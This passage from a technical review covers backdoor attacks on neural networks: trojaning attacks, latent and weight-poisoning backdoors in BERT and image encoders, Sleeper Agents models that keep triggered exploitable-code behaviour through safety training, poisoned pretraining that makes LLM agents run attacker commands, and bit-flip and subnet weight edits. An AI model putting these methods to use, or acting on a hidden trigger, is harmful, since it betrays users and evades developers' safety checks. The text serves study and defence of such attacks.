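where W(j,t) is the weight from neuron j of the preceding layer to neuron t. They compared the neuron that this rule picked in VGG-Face, number 81, with one picked at random, number 11. The same procedure raised neuron 81 from 0 to 107.06 and left neuron 11 at 0. After the rest of the attack, the backdoor based on neuron 81 worked on 91.6% of stamped original faces, against 47.4% for neuron 11. Clean accuracy was also better, at 71.7% against 57.3%. A single random neuron is thin evidence for the rule, though it does show that the choice of neuron can matter a great deal.

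The rule does not depend on where the trigger will go. Liu and colleagues describe the chosen neurons as easy to drive from the masked region, but the formula contains no mask, and it picked neuron 81 for all three trigger shapes they tried on the face model. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, describes the attack as exciting neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. Such neurons would suit an attacker well, but the published rule does not select for them, because it does not measure how often a neuron fires on ordinary inputs.

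The attacker also has to choose a layer, and layers in the middle of the network worked best. A convolutional neuron near the input responds to only a small part of the image, and so to only a small part of the trigger. If the attacker chooses a layer near the output, few layers remain to retrain.

### Reconstructing the training data

The attacker still has no pictures of the people VGG-Face recognises. Liu and colleagues generate substitutes by running a similar optimisation on the whole image, once for each label. They start from an average of many faces in an unrelated public dataset, for which the network's confidence in the desired label, p(x), is about 0.1. They then adjust the pixels to minimise (1 − p(x))² until p(x) is close to 1.

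Images made this way are full of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and a network retrained on them might learn the noise. After each step, Liu and colleagues therefore replace the image x with a smoother image y that minimises

½ Σ (xₙ − yₙ)² + λ Σ √((yᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − yᵢ,ⱼ)² + (yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − yᵢ,ⱼ)²).

The first sum keeps y close to x, the second penalises differences between neighbours, and λ sets the balance between them. In their example, smoothing raised the final clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%, a difference of 1.7 points, though they describe it as a gain of 2.7%.

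Most of the reconstructed images look nothing like the person whose label they carry, but they are still useful, probably because they capture the network's existing outputs, so training on them penalises any change to those outputs. The technique comes from model inversion, which other researchers had used to extract confidential information from models. Here it keeps the altered model accurate to avoid raising suspicion.

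### Retraining the last part of the network

For each reconstructed image, the attacker makes two training examples, the image with its own label and a copy stamped with the trigger and given the target label. The attacker then retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output, which saves a lot of time. The trigger excites the neuron just as strongly after retraining because nothing between the pixels and the neuron has changed.

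The paper's simplified diagram shows why so little retraining is enough. In it, the weight from the chosen neuron to the target label rises from 0.5 to 1. This change adds 5 to the target's score when the trigger is present and the neuron's value is 10, but only 0.05 when the value is 0.1. Retraining also lowers other weights leading to the target, which offsets the small rise in its score on ordinary images.

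This arithmetic is also why Liu and colleagues rejected an arbitrary logo, even though a real company's logo would look more natural. An arbitrary logo changes many neurons slightly but none strongly. To turn those small changes into a high score for the target, the attacker would have to enlarge many weights that ordinary images also use. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this idea, assuming that the attacker had part of the training data. They looked for neurons whose values changed noticeably when they stamped a logo on the images, then increased the weights from those neurons to the labels. The backdoor worked on 64% of stamped images, and clean accuracy was 65%. They adjusted the weights directly instead of retraining, so the comparison with their main attack is imperfect.

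Another option would be to skip the inner neuron and compute a trigger that excites the target label's output directly. Liu and colleagues tried both on VGG-Face with the same trigger size and transparency:

| What the trigger excites | Clean accuracy (%) | Success on stamped original faces (%) | Success on stamped external faces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner neuron | 78.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Output neuron | 78.0 | 18.7 | 39.7 |

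During the optimisation, the output trigger reached a value of 0.987 for the target label, but this was on an empty background. When the trigger is placed on a real face, the face supplies evidence for somebody else. An attacker who uses an inner neuron can retrain the later layers until the trigger outweighs the face, but there are no layers after the output neuron to retrain.

Liu and colleagues tried another idea that also assumed some access to the training data. They trained backdoored models on larger and larger portions of it and tried to extrapolate the weights that the full dataset would have produced. Their best formula gave 64% clean accuracy and a 68% attack success rate.

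### Five applications

Liu and colleagues attacked four classifiers and a driving network. They tested each classifier on the data that came with it, which they call the original data, and on similar external data from the internet. They used the original data only to measure the results. The accuracies before the attack are calculated from the reported changes, and the hours are the total for all three phases on a laptop without a graphics processor.

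| Classifier | Layers | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Success, original data (%) | Success, external data (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 38 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 95.5 | 100 | 87.2 |
| Speech | 19 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 7.1 |
| Age | 19 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 100 | 100 | 6.9 |
| Sentence attitude | 3 | 79.0 | 75.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 1.7 |

They report that, on average across the four classifiers, the attack added 2.35% test error and succeeded on 96.58% of stamped original data and 97.15% of stamped external data. These averages exclude the driving model.

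The speech trigger is a short noise that people can hardly hear, and in one example it makes the network recognise a spoken "five" as "seven". The age trigger makes the network place a woman over 60 in the 0 to 2 age group. Liu and colleagues explain in their 2017 technical report that the trigger for the sentence classifier, which labels sentences as positive or negative, is a sequence of five neutral words at a fixed position. With a three-word trigger, the success rate on the original data fell to 76.6%. An accurate classifier with no backdoor would already score about 50% if the two labels were equally common, so the success rates for the sentence classifier are less impressive than they look.

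The driving network steers a car in a simulator, where the trigger is a roadside billboard. Without the billboard, the steering error was 0.018 both before and after the attack. With it, the error rose to 0.393, and the car turned right and went off the track.

For faces, the attack's success depended heavily on the trigger's appearance. A square covering 7% of the image worked on 98.8% of stamped original faces when it was opaque, 86.8% when it was 30% transparent and 36.2% when it was 70% transparent. Clean accuracy stayed near 72% at all three transparency levels. Shrinking an opaque trigger to 4% of the image lowered success to 71.5% and clean accuracy to 55.2%, while enlarging it to 10% gave 100% success with no loss of accuracy. A watermark spread thinly across the whole picture reached only 59.1% success. Using more neurons lowered success, from 86.8% for one neuron to 53.4% for a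 whole layer.

Liu and colleagues list the face trigger behind the 95.5% result as 70% transparent, but their detailed figures suggest it was 30% transparent. A reader who takes the label literally would therefore think the attack much stealthier than it was.

The paper also understates the time. Liu and colleagues write that they can attack a very complex model within a day, but their measurements for VGG-Face add up to more than three and a half days. Reconstructing the training data took 5,000 minutes, or about two minutes for each of the 2,622 people. Their conference slides give the time as several days. Even so, a few days on a laptop is much less than the weeks or months they say it takes to train such a model. Later attacks are far faster. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that needs no data and puts a backdoor into a 200-class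 model in 73.3 milliseconds.

An attacker who can get hold of a public dataset can also include it in the retraining. The altered model then scores better than the original on that dataset, partly because it has memorised the examples. The age classifier gained 7.9 points, and VGG16, a widely used image classifier, gained 2.7. A user who chooses between models by their scores on a public dataset might therefore prefer the one with the backdoor. But the backdoor often became less reliable, and its success rate on stamped original faces fell to 67.2%.

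### Signs of tampering

As a defence, Liu and colleagues suggest checking how a model's wrong answers are distributed over the labels. In the original face network they were spread almost evenly, while in the altered one a single label stood out, which was the attacker's target. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether these mistakes came from clean or stamped images. If the pattern appears only with stamped images, it is of little use to a defender who does not know the trigger.

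They also tried two existing defences against adversarial examples, which simplify the image before the network classifies it. Reducing the number of colours made the attack succeed more often. Blurring worked better than they acknowledge. In their table, a moderate blur lowers the attack's success on original faces by 19 points and clean accuracy by 3, even though they had retrained the model on blurred clean images with wrong labels to make blurring reduce clean accuracy more. They nonetheless argue that blurring lowers both by about the same amount, so users would have no reason to adopt it. On external faces, blurring made almost no difference.

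The attack also leaves a trace in the weights. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, examined the altered models that Liu and colleagues had released. For each label, they averaged the last-layer weights that feed into its score. In two face models and two speech models, the target label's average was clearly higher than all the others. This is to be expected, because the attack retrains only the later layers, so the link between the trigger and the target has to be stored there. In the speech models, the target's average rose almost twice as much when the attacker had chosen a neuron in a later layer. The method missed the backdoor in the age classifier, where the target's average also rose but had started unusually low and did not end up the highest.

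Yingqi Liu later used the idea of exciting inner neurons to detect trojans. His dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, describes a scanner that stimulates neurons one at a time, measures how the outputs change, and tries to reconstruct a trigger for any suspicious neuron.

### Compared with BadNets

In BadNets, the attacker picks a trigger pattern and trains the network to respond to it. The trojaning attack instead fits the trigger to the model by computing a pattern that already excites one of its neurons. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin later adjusted the trigger and the weights together.

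The BadNets attacker needs the training data and control of the training, while the trojaning attacker needs a finished model with readable weights, a few hours or days of computing and a way to get people to download the altered copy. For faces, some unrelated public pictures also help as a starting point. This scenario is still realistic. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025), which covers networks that identify radio devices by their signals, assumes nearly the same attacker, who retrains a clean public model and uploads it as an improved version.

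In return, the trojaning attacker gives up some control over the trigger's appearance. A BadNets attacker can use an ordinary yellow Post-it note, while the trojaning attacker chooses only the trigger's shape and position. The colours depend on the model, so a physical attack would require printing an odd-looking sticker.

Pang and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger under equal conditions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In their version, both attacks retrain a clean model similarly on stamped examples, so the difference comes mainly from the trigger. With a faint trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, BadNets succeeded 72.4% of the time and the trojaning attack 91.5%. With an opaque trigger of the same size, the figures were 94.5% and 100%. In *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), both attacks reached 100% on CIFAR-10. A fitted trigger thus helps most when the attacker wants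 it to be hard to see. But on larger photographs, with a faint trigger of 7 by 7 pixels, both attacks did little better than the 10% expected by chance.

### When the user retrains the model

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a user adapts the altered model to a new task. They retrained the last two layers of a backdoored age classifier to recognise gender. The new task had no "0 to 2 years" label for the trigger to produce, so they counted the attack as successful if the trigger caused errors.

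| Starting model | Accuracy on clean faces (%) | Accuracy on stamped faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| Altered | 76.2 | 56.0 |

As with the Swedish road signs in BadNets, the trigger still disturbs the network, but the attacker can no longer choose the answer. With two possible answers, 56% is not much better than guessing.

If the labels stay the same, the target can survive as well. The trojaning attack still succeeded 89.6% of the time after Pang and colleagues retrained only the final classifier on CIFAR-10, but 27.1% of the time after they fine-tuned the whole network, slightly below the 30.4% for BadNets. A likely reason is that full fine-tuning also changes the layers between the pixels and the chosen neuron, and the attacker had computed the trigger for the original layers.

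## 2019 to 2026: Poisoned backdoors that survive further training

When users adapted a model with a BadNets or trojaning backdoor to a new task, the trigger still caused errors, but the attacker could no longer choose the label. From 2019 on, researchers designed backdoors to survive the user's training.

Fine-tuning can destroy a backdoor in two ways. A user with a new task discards the old last layer, which removes the link from the trigger to the target label. Even if the user keeps the same labels, training changes the weights between the trigger and the output, because ordinary examples use many of the same weights. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new data tends to lose abilities that the new data doesn't exercise. Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so fine-tuning damages the backdoor only as a side effect, and whether the backdoor survives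 depends on how many of its weights the ordinary examples change, and by how much. An attacker can put the backdoor in weights that the user won't change, or shape it so that the user's training does little damage.

### Latent backdoors

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, put the backdoor in layers that the user freezes. Their attacker also targets a class that the published model doesn't have yet. For example, an attacker might expect a company to adapt a celebrity face model to recognise its employees, and want anyone who wears the trigger to pass as one particular employee. The attacker needs some pictures of that employee and of other people, but none of the company's data.

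Ordinary poisoning can't do this, because the model has no label for the employee. Yao and colleagues instead tie the trigger to the employee's internal representation, meaning the activations that pictures of the employee produce at some inner layer K:

1. Replace the model's last layer and retrain the model to tell the target from other people.
2. Adjust the trigger's pixels so that stamped pictures of other people produce activations at layer K close to the target's.
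3. Adjust the weights to bring the two sets of activations even closer.
4. Put the original last layer back, which removes the target's label.
5. Publish the model with the advice to freeze at least the first K layers.

The third step minimises

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ D(F_K(x′), φ).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on a clean picture x with label y. In the second term, F_K(x′) is the list of activations at layer K for the stamped picture x′, φ is the average of that list over the target's own pictures, and D is the mean squared difference between the two lists. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

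At this point the backdoor is only latent, because the model has no label for the employee and so cannot output it. The user then adds that label and trains the last layers on photographs of the staff. Those layers learn to map activations near φ to the employee's name. A stamped picture of a stranger produces almost the same activations, so the last layers can hardly distinguish it from a picture of the employee, however the user trains them. The attacker therefore keeps control of the label, unlike in the BadNets test with Swedish signs.

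In the table, "several pictures" means 3 to 50, depending on the task. The two accuracy columns show results for users who started from the backdoored model made with several pictures and for users who started from a clean model. All figures are percentages.

| User's task | Success, several pictures of the target | Success, one picture | Clean accuracy, backdoored start | Clean accuracy, clean start |
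|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| American traffic signs | 100 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Faces | 100 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Irises | 100 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

Yao and colleagues call the accuracies comparable, which is fair for three of the tasks, but the face model lost 5.6 points. A user who had also tried another face model might well notice the difference.

The attack also worked when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the user's data. Using phone photographs of real stop signs, it had a 100% success rate against a model that the user later adapted to American signs. In another test, the attacker targeted several politicians at once because it wasn't known which of them a future system would include. The success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to about 60% with nine.

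All of this assumes that the user freezes the earlier layers, as advised. In a 16-layer face model with the backdoor at layer 14, success dropped to 0% as soon as the user's training changed any earlier layer. Yao and colleagues couldn't just move the backdoor to a much earlier layer, because the early layers have so many activations that the optimisation often failed to converge. The assumption was reasonable for images in 2019, when Google and Facebook advised users in their tutorials to retrain only the last layer. Users also had a reason not to retrain more layers, because doing so on a small dataset lowered clean accuracy.

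### Poisoning weights that the user will change

Text was a harder case, because people who adapt a language model such as Google's BERT usually fine-tune all of it. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, began with what a single step of that fine-tuning does to a backdoor. Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when triggered inputs get the target label, and let L_FT be the loss that the user minimises. One step with learning rate η changes the poisoning loss by approximately

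−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT,

where ∇ stands for the gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the product is positive, the user's step happens to strengthen the backdoor. If it is negative, the two aims conflict and the step weakens it.

Suppose a model has two weights, the poisoning gradient is (2, 1), and the user's gradient is (−1, 0.5). The inner product of the gradients is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so one step of the user's training with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.15. If the user's gradient were (1, −1), the inner product would be 1, and the same size of step would lower the poisoning loss by about 0.1.

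The attacker therefore trains the model on

L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT).

The second term penalises conflict, and equals 1.5λ in the first example and zero in the second. Minimising the sum leads to weights where the backdoor works and the user's first fine-tuning step is unlikely to undo it. However, the formula accounts for only one of the many steps in fine-tuning. It also contains the user's loss, which an attacker without the user's dataset has to estimate from a similar public dataset.

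The other part of the attack is specific to text. The first layer of a language model is a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word. Kurita and colleagues use rare words as triggers, so the user's training hardly ever updates their rows. Before poisoning the model, they overwrite these rows with the average embedding of several words that point strongly to the target label, a step they call embedding surgery. For the label "positive review", those would be words like "great" and "amazing". The later layers then receive the rare word as if it were strong praise.

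A backdoor stored this way may stop working if the user changes the tokeniser, the program that splits text into pieces. The trigger word may then map to different rows of the embedding table, and the model would never look up the altered ones. This is an inference from the attack's design, not an experimental result. Users seldom change a tokeniser, because they would then have to train new embeddings.

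The table shows success rates in percent for the full attack on BERT. The attacker wanted the model to classify negative film reviews as positive, offensive posts as harmless and spam as legitimate mail. The rates include only inputs from outside the target class. For the last two columns, the user fine-tuned with a learning rate 2.5 times as high and a quarter as many examples per step.

| Task | User's dataset known | Only a similar dataset | Known, harsher fine-tuning | Similar, harsher fine-tuning |
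|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 100 | 63.1 | 50.0–55.8 |
| Offensive posts | 100 | 96.7–100 | 100 | 81.7–91.3 |
| Spam | 57.8 | 60.5 | – | – |

For reviews and posts, the attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the user's dataset. For spam, not knowing it weakened the attack more than the success rates suggest. When the attacker had only a similar dataset, the filter's score on clean email (macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 99.0 to 68.8, too low for anyone to keep using the filter. With the user's own dataset, the score was 98.8. Kurita and colleagues think spam is hard to disguise because it contains so many obvious signs.

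Under gentle fine-tuning, the special methods were often unnecessary. Plain poisoning, with neither the penalty nor the surgery, also reached a 100% success rate on film reviews in three of four settings, although with somewhat lower clean accuracy. In the fourth, its success rate was 14.5%. The methods mattered more when the user trained harder, because plain poisoning then succeeded only 10.3% to 39.5% of the time.

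The higher learning rate seems to explain almost all of the backdoor's weakening in Kurita and colleagues' results, though they also blame the smaller batches. Raising the learning rate alone cut the backdoor's success on film reviews from 100% to 65.0%, while shrinking the batches alone left it at 99.7%. Switching to a different optimiser or adding a little weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly, made no difference. As a countermeasure, they suggest a learning rate just short of the point where training breaks down, although a clean model they fine-tuned with the harsher settings was two points less accurate.

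In another test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies. The model classified every negative review containing one of the names as positive, and its clean accuracy was 92%. An attacker with a trigger like this doesn't have to insert it later, because people who write about the company will use its name.

### Early layers and shared encoders

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, explained the effect of the learning rate by which layers hold the backdoor. When the attacker computes the poisoning loss only at the output, training mainly changes the last layers, which fine-tuning also changes most. Li and colleagues computed the loss at every layer, so that the early ones also learned to respond to the trigger. At five times Kurita and colleagues' standard learning rate, the backdoor still worked on 56.5%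 of film reviews, against 18.0% with the gradient penalty and 12.0% with plain poisoning. A clean model made the same mistake 8.9% of the time. The comparison left out embedding surgery, so it doesn't include Kurita and colleagues' strongest attack. The latent backdoor vanished when the user retrained early layers, but Li and colleagues' result suggests that retraining those layers may not help if they barely change. The latent backdoor was probably more fragile because it needed a close match between activations, which depend on early filters shared by all images, whereas a rare word has its own embedding.

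*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) extended latent backdoors to image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features from which users build their own classifiers. The attacker takes one picture of the target class, such as a truck, and trains the encoder to give every image stamped with the trigger features similar to the truck's. Other terms in the loss keep the features of clean images where they were. The attacker needs no labelled data from the user's task. With a different trigger for each task, a single encoder passed backdoors to three classifiers at once, with success rates of 93.4%, 100% and 100%. The attack depends on the user's classifier recognising the attacker's picture. With two other truck pictures, which the classifier got wrong, success was 11.6% and 0.2%, but using all three pictures together brought it back to 99.2%. The users in these experiments kept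 the encoder fixed, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

After pretraining, developers train chat models further in several rounds, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, ran the first large test of whether such safety training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date and exploitable code when it gave the following year (described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Other models had a fixed string as the trigger. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out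 the bad behaviour and trained the model not to produce it.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models behaved much like clean ones when it was absent. The backdoors persisted best in the larger models and in those trained to reason in hidden text before answering.

Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by making models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that prompts that nearly matched it no longer set off the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety. If the search for prompts that set off the backdoor finds only near misses, the model can reach the same low loss either by dropping the backdoor or by applying it more narrowly.

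Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose and controlled the training that created them, so their results don't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how many published models contain backdoors. They also added the backdoors by fine-tuning models that had already finished pretraining. An outsider who can only put text on the web has to insert a backdoor during pretraining, and it then has to survive all the training that follows.

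### Poisoned pretraining data

Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant such a backdoor. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion. The attack failed with 100 documents. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which researchers can measure during pretraining.

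The same pattern held when the attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data instead. In tests on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success of a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

To test how long these backdoors last, Souly and colleagues also taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. How fast it fell also depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. Of two backdoors that both started near 100%, one faded faster at first but had the higher success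 rate after 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no general rule from this because they had only three mixtures to compare.

Backdoors survived less well through post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not assess realistic post-training, and they report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the simpler version they tried. Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported in 2024 that, after they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, a gibberish backdoor persisted but one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies only to planting a backdoor, and one that lasts until release may require far more.

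Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining through agent training. The backdoor makes the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer, first through supervised fine-tuning, then training on human preferences, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

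They compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents that state the connection between trigger and command as fact. They also used two kinds of trigger. The first is a rare string that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The second is a family of ordinary file paths that can turn up in the victim's own request, like the company names in Kurita and colleagues' film reviews.

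The table gives success rates in percent after all three stages, for models poisoned with declarations at 0.1%. A request counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command, so the rates for single attempts are lower.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

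Demonstrations did much worse. In the largest model they reached 3.2% with the file paths and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned response, whereas a false fact remains because nothing in post-training corrects it. They did not test this explanation directly.

Success was low right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format and raised success in the largest model to 92.0% with the file paths. The two later stages hardly changed it. As with latent backdoors, the developer's clean training made the backdoor usable, so a check right after pretraining would have missed most of it. Later checks on ordinary inputs would not have helped either, because the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Their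 general test scores after pretraining were also within a point of a clean model's.

The 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that plant a gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, though only with the rare string. The largest model still ran the command on 1.4% of requests with 2,500 poisoned documents, and on 0.8% with about 50,000. More poison is very unlikely to have weakened the attack, so the difference is probably chance. These were single runs, and results varied a lot between runs. At the full 0.1%, the baseline run reached 20.0%, while the average over three runs was 10.5%.

 

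Other recent work revisits the gradient conflict that Kurita and colleagues described. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) discusses P-Trojan, an attack by Cui and colleagues that chooses the trigger's tokens so that the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task align. The paper's own method keeps the trigger fixed and uses a small set of added weights to refine a model that already has a backdoor, so that the backdoor better withstands later reinforcement learning.

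Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the largest commercial models, because attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tried. However, their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and other attacks don't follow the same pattern. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a range of fine-tuning attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. A backdoor that carries over between languages, which earlier work had reported as nearly perfect in larger models, failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

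## 2018 to 2022: Backdoors written directly into the weights

From 2018 on, researchers tried to create backdoors by directly editing a trained model's weights. Every backdoor described so far came from some kind of training. Even the trojaning attack, which works without the original training data, retrains the model's last layers on generated images. Gu and colleagues edited weights by hand, but only to amplify a backdoor that poisoned data had already created.

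### The first edits

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, searched for a backdoor by changing weights at random. The attacker wants a face recognition system to accept their face as that of a particular user. The trigger is the attacker's own face, so no image has to be altered. The system turns each photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers and accepts the person if the list is similar enough to the one stored for the claimed user. Dumford and Scheirer took a 50-layer network, added random amounts to 1% of the weights in its first layer, and tested the result on about 10,000 photographs. After a batch of trials, they kept the version that accepted the attacker most often, as long as accuracy on everyone else had fallen by less than 1.5 points. They then repeated the process from that version with a different set of weights.

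They ran 300 to 400 trials for each of 150 pairs of attacker and user. For 15% of the pairs, the search produced a network that accepted the attacker at least 40% of the time. A couple of hundred trials took 12 to 18 hours even on graphics processors, because the search chose changes at random, without any information about which ones would help.

Gradients provide that information. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) retrained a finished model on its original training data plus a triggered copy of every example, but kept each weight within a small distance ε of its original value. With ε = 0.01, a weight of 0.300 has to stay between 0.290 and 0.310. After each training step, they moved any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit. The loss rewards the target label on triggered inputs and agreement with the original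 model's answers on clean ones. This method still requires training and the original training data, but it produces a model that differs very little from the original.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a black 5-by-5-pixel patch as the trigger. All figures except the limits are percentages. The original accuracy was 91.5% for the 20-layer network and 93.3% for the 56-layer one.

| Limit ε | Clean accuracy, 20 layers | Success, 20 layers | Clean accuracy, 56 layers | Success, 56 layers |
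|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 86.8 | 18.1 | 89.3 | 75.4 |
| 0.005 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| 0.01 | 89.8 | 99.8 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| None | 90.2 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 100.0 |

Under a tight limit, the backdoor works less often and clean accuracy falls further. The deeper network is easier to attack under such a limit, presumably because it has more weights that can each contribute a little. Garg and colleagues suggest that such small changes could pass for the rounding errors from converting a model to a less precise number format.

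Both of these attacks change the model's file. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) instead targets the copy in a computer's working memory while the model is running. The attack relies on row hammer, a hardware weakness that lets a program flip bits in some memory cells by repeatedly accessing others. The file on disk stays the same, so checking it before loading does not detect the attack.

The attacker wants to flip as few bits as possible. As in the trojaning attack, the attacker first fits a trigger to a few influential neurons, in this case neurons just before the last layer. The attacker then uses gradient descent on a private copy of the model to find new values for the weights connecting those neurons to the target label, and compares the old and new values to see which bits differ. A single flip can change a weight substantially. For example, if a model stores each weight as an 8-bit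 whole number, flipping the first bit of −100 turns it into 28.

On CIFAR-10, flipping 84 of 88 million bits made the backdoor work on 92% of triggered images, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. With 413 flips, clean accuracy was 89.1% and the success rate 93.2%. The method did worse on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Changing 150 weights there cut clean accuracy from 99.6% to 73.9%, and the backdoor worked on only 73.8% of triggered images. Rakin and colleagues calculated which bits to flip and relied on other researchers' work for flipping them in hardware. *Aegis* (2023) reports a feasibility test that flipped the 10 bits needed for this attack on a 32-layer network, and a defence that cut the attack's success rate to 2.0%.

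An attacker who can overwrite weights on somebody's device may still be unable to run the model there, let alone compute gradients. Qi, Zhu and Xie (2021), in *Subnet Replacement*, proposed an edit that requires knowing the architecture but none of the weights. The attacker trains a very narrow network, often one channel wide (a channel is the output of one filter), to give a large output such as 20 when the trigger is present and about 0 otherwise. The attacker then overwrites a channel of the victim's model with this network, layer by layer, sets the connections between the narrow network and the rest of the model to zero, and connects its output to the target label. The choice of channel hardly matters, because large networks have redundant channels.

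The fuller study, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021), replaced one channel of a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell by 0.02 points. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the success rate was over 99% and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. The attack cuts the connections between the replaced channel and the rest of the network, which should leave blocks of exact zeros in the weights that a defender could look for.

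### A second network beside the first

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, left all the original weights unchanged and added a second network. This network, called TrojanNet, has 32 neurons and reads a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. They trained it to recognise 4,368 patterns, one for each way to make exactly 5 of the 16 pixels black and the rest white, and to output zeros for everything else, including random patches of ordinary photographs.

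An added merge layer combines 0.7 times TrojanNet's output with 0.3 times the model's probabilities. On a clean picture, TrojanNet contributes nothing, so the model's top label stays the same. When one of the patterns appears, TrojanNet gives that pattern's label a score of 1, which contributes 0.7, while the model can contribute at most 0.3 to any other label. With a separate pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, every trigger worked every time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Poisoning scales much less well. When Tang and colleagues used it to plant eight backdoors in one traffic sign classifier, the success rate fell from 97.4% with a single backdoor to 52.3%.

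TrojanNet's drawback is that it changes the architecture, which Gu and colleagues had ruled out for BadNets. A user who downloads a whole model along with its code might not check, but anyone who compares it with the published architecture will find a second network and a merge layer. The channel that Qi and colleagues replace has much the same effect without adding anything to the architecture.

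### Neurons as logic gates

Hong and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed, but they built the backdoor out of the model's existing neurons. They started from the fact that a single ReLU neuron can perform a logical operation if its inputs are 0 (false) or 1 (true). A neuron with one input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 is a NOT gate, since it outputs 1 for an input of 0 and 0 for an input of 1. With two inputs and two weights of 1, the bias determines the operation:

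| Inputs | Weighted sum | AND neuron (bias −1) | OR neuron (bias 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Any positive output counts as true, so the 2 in the last row does no harm.

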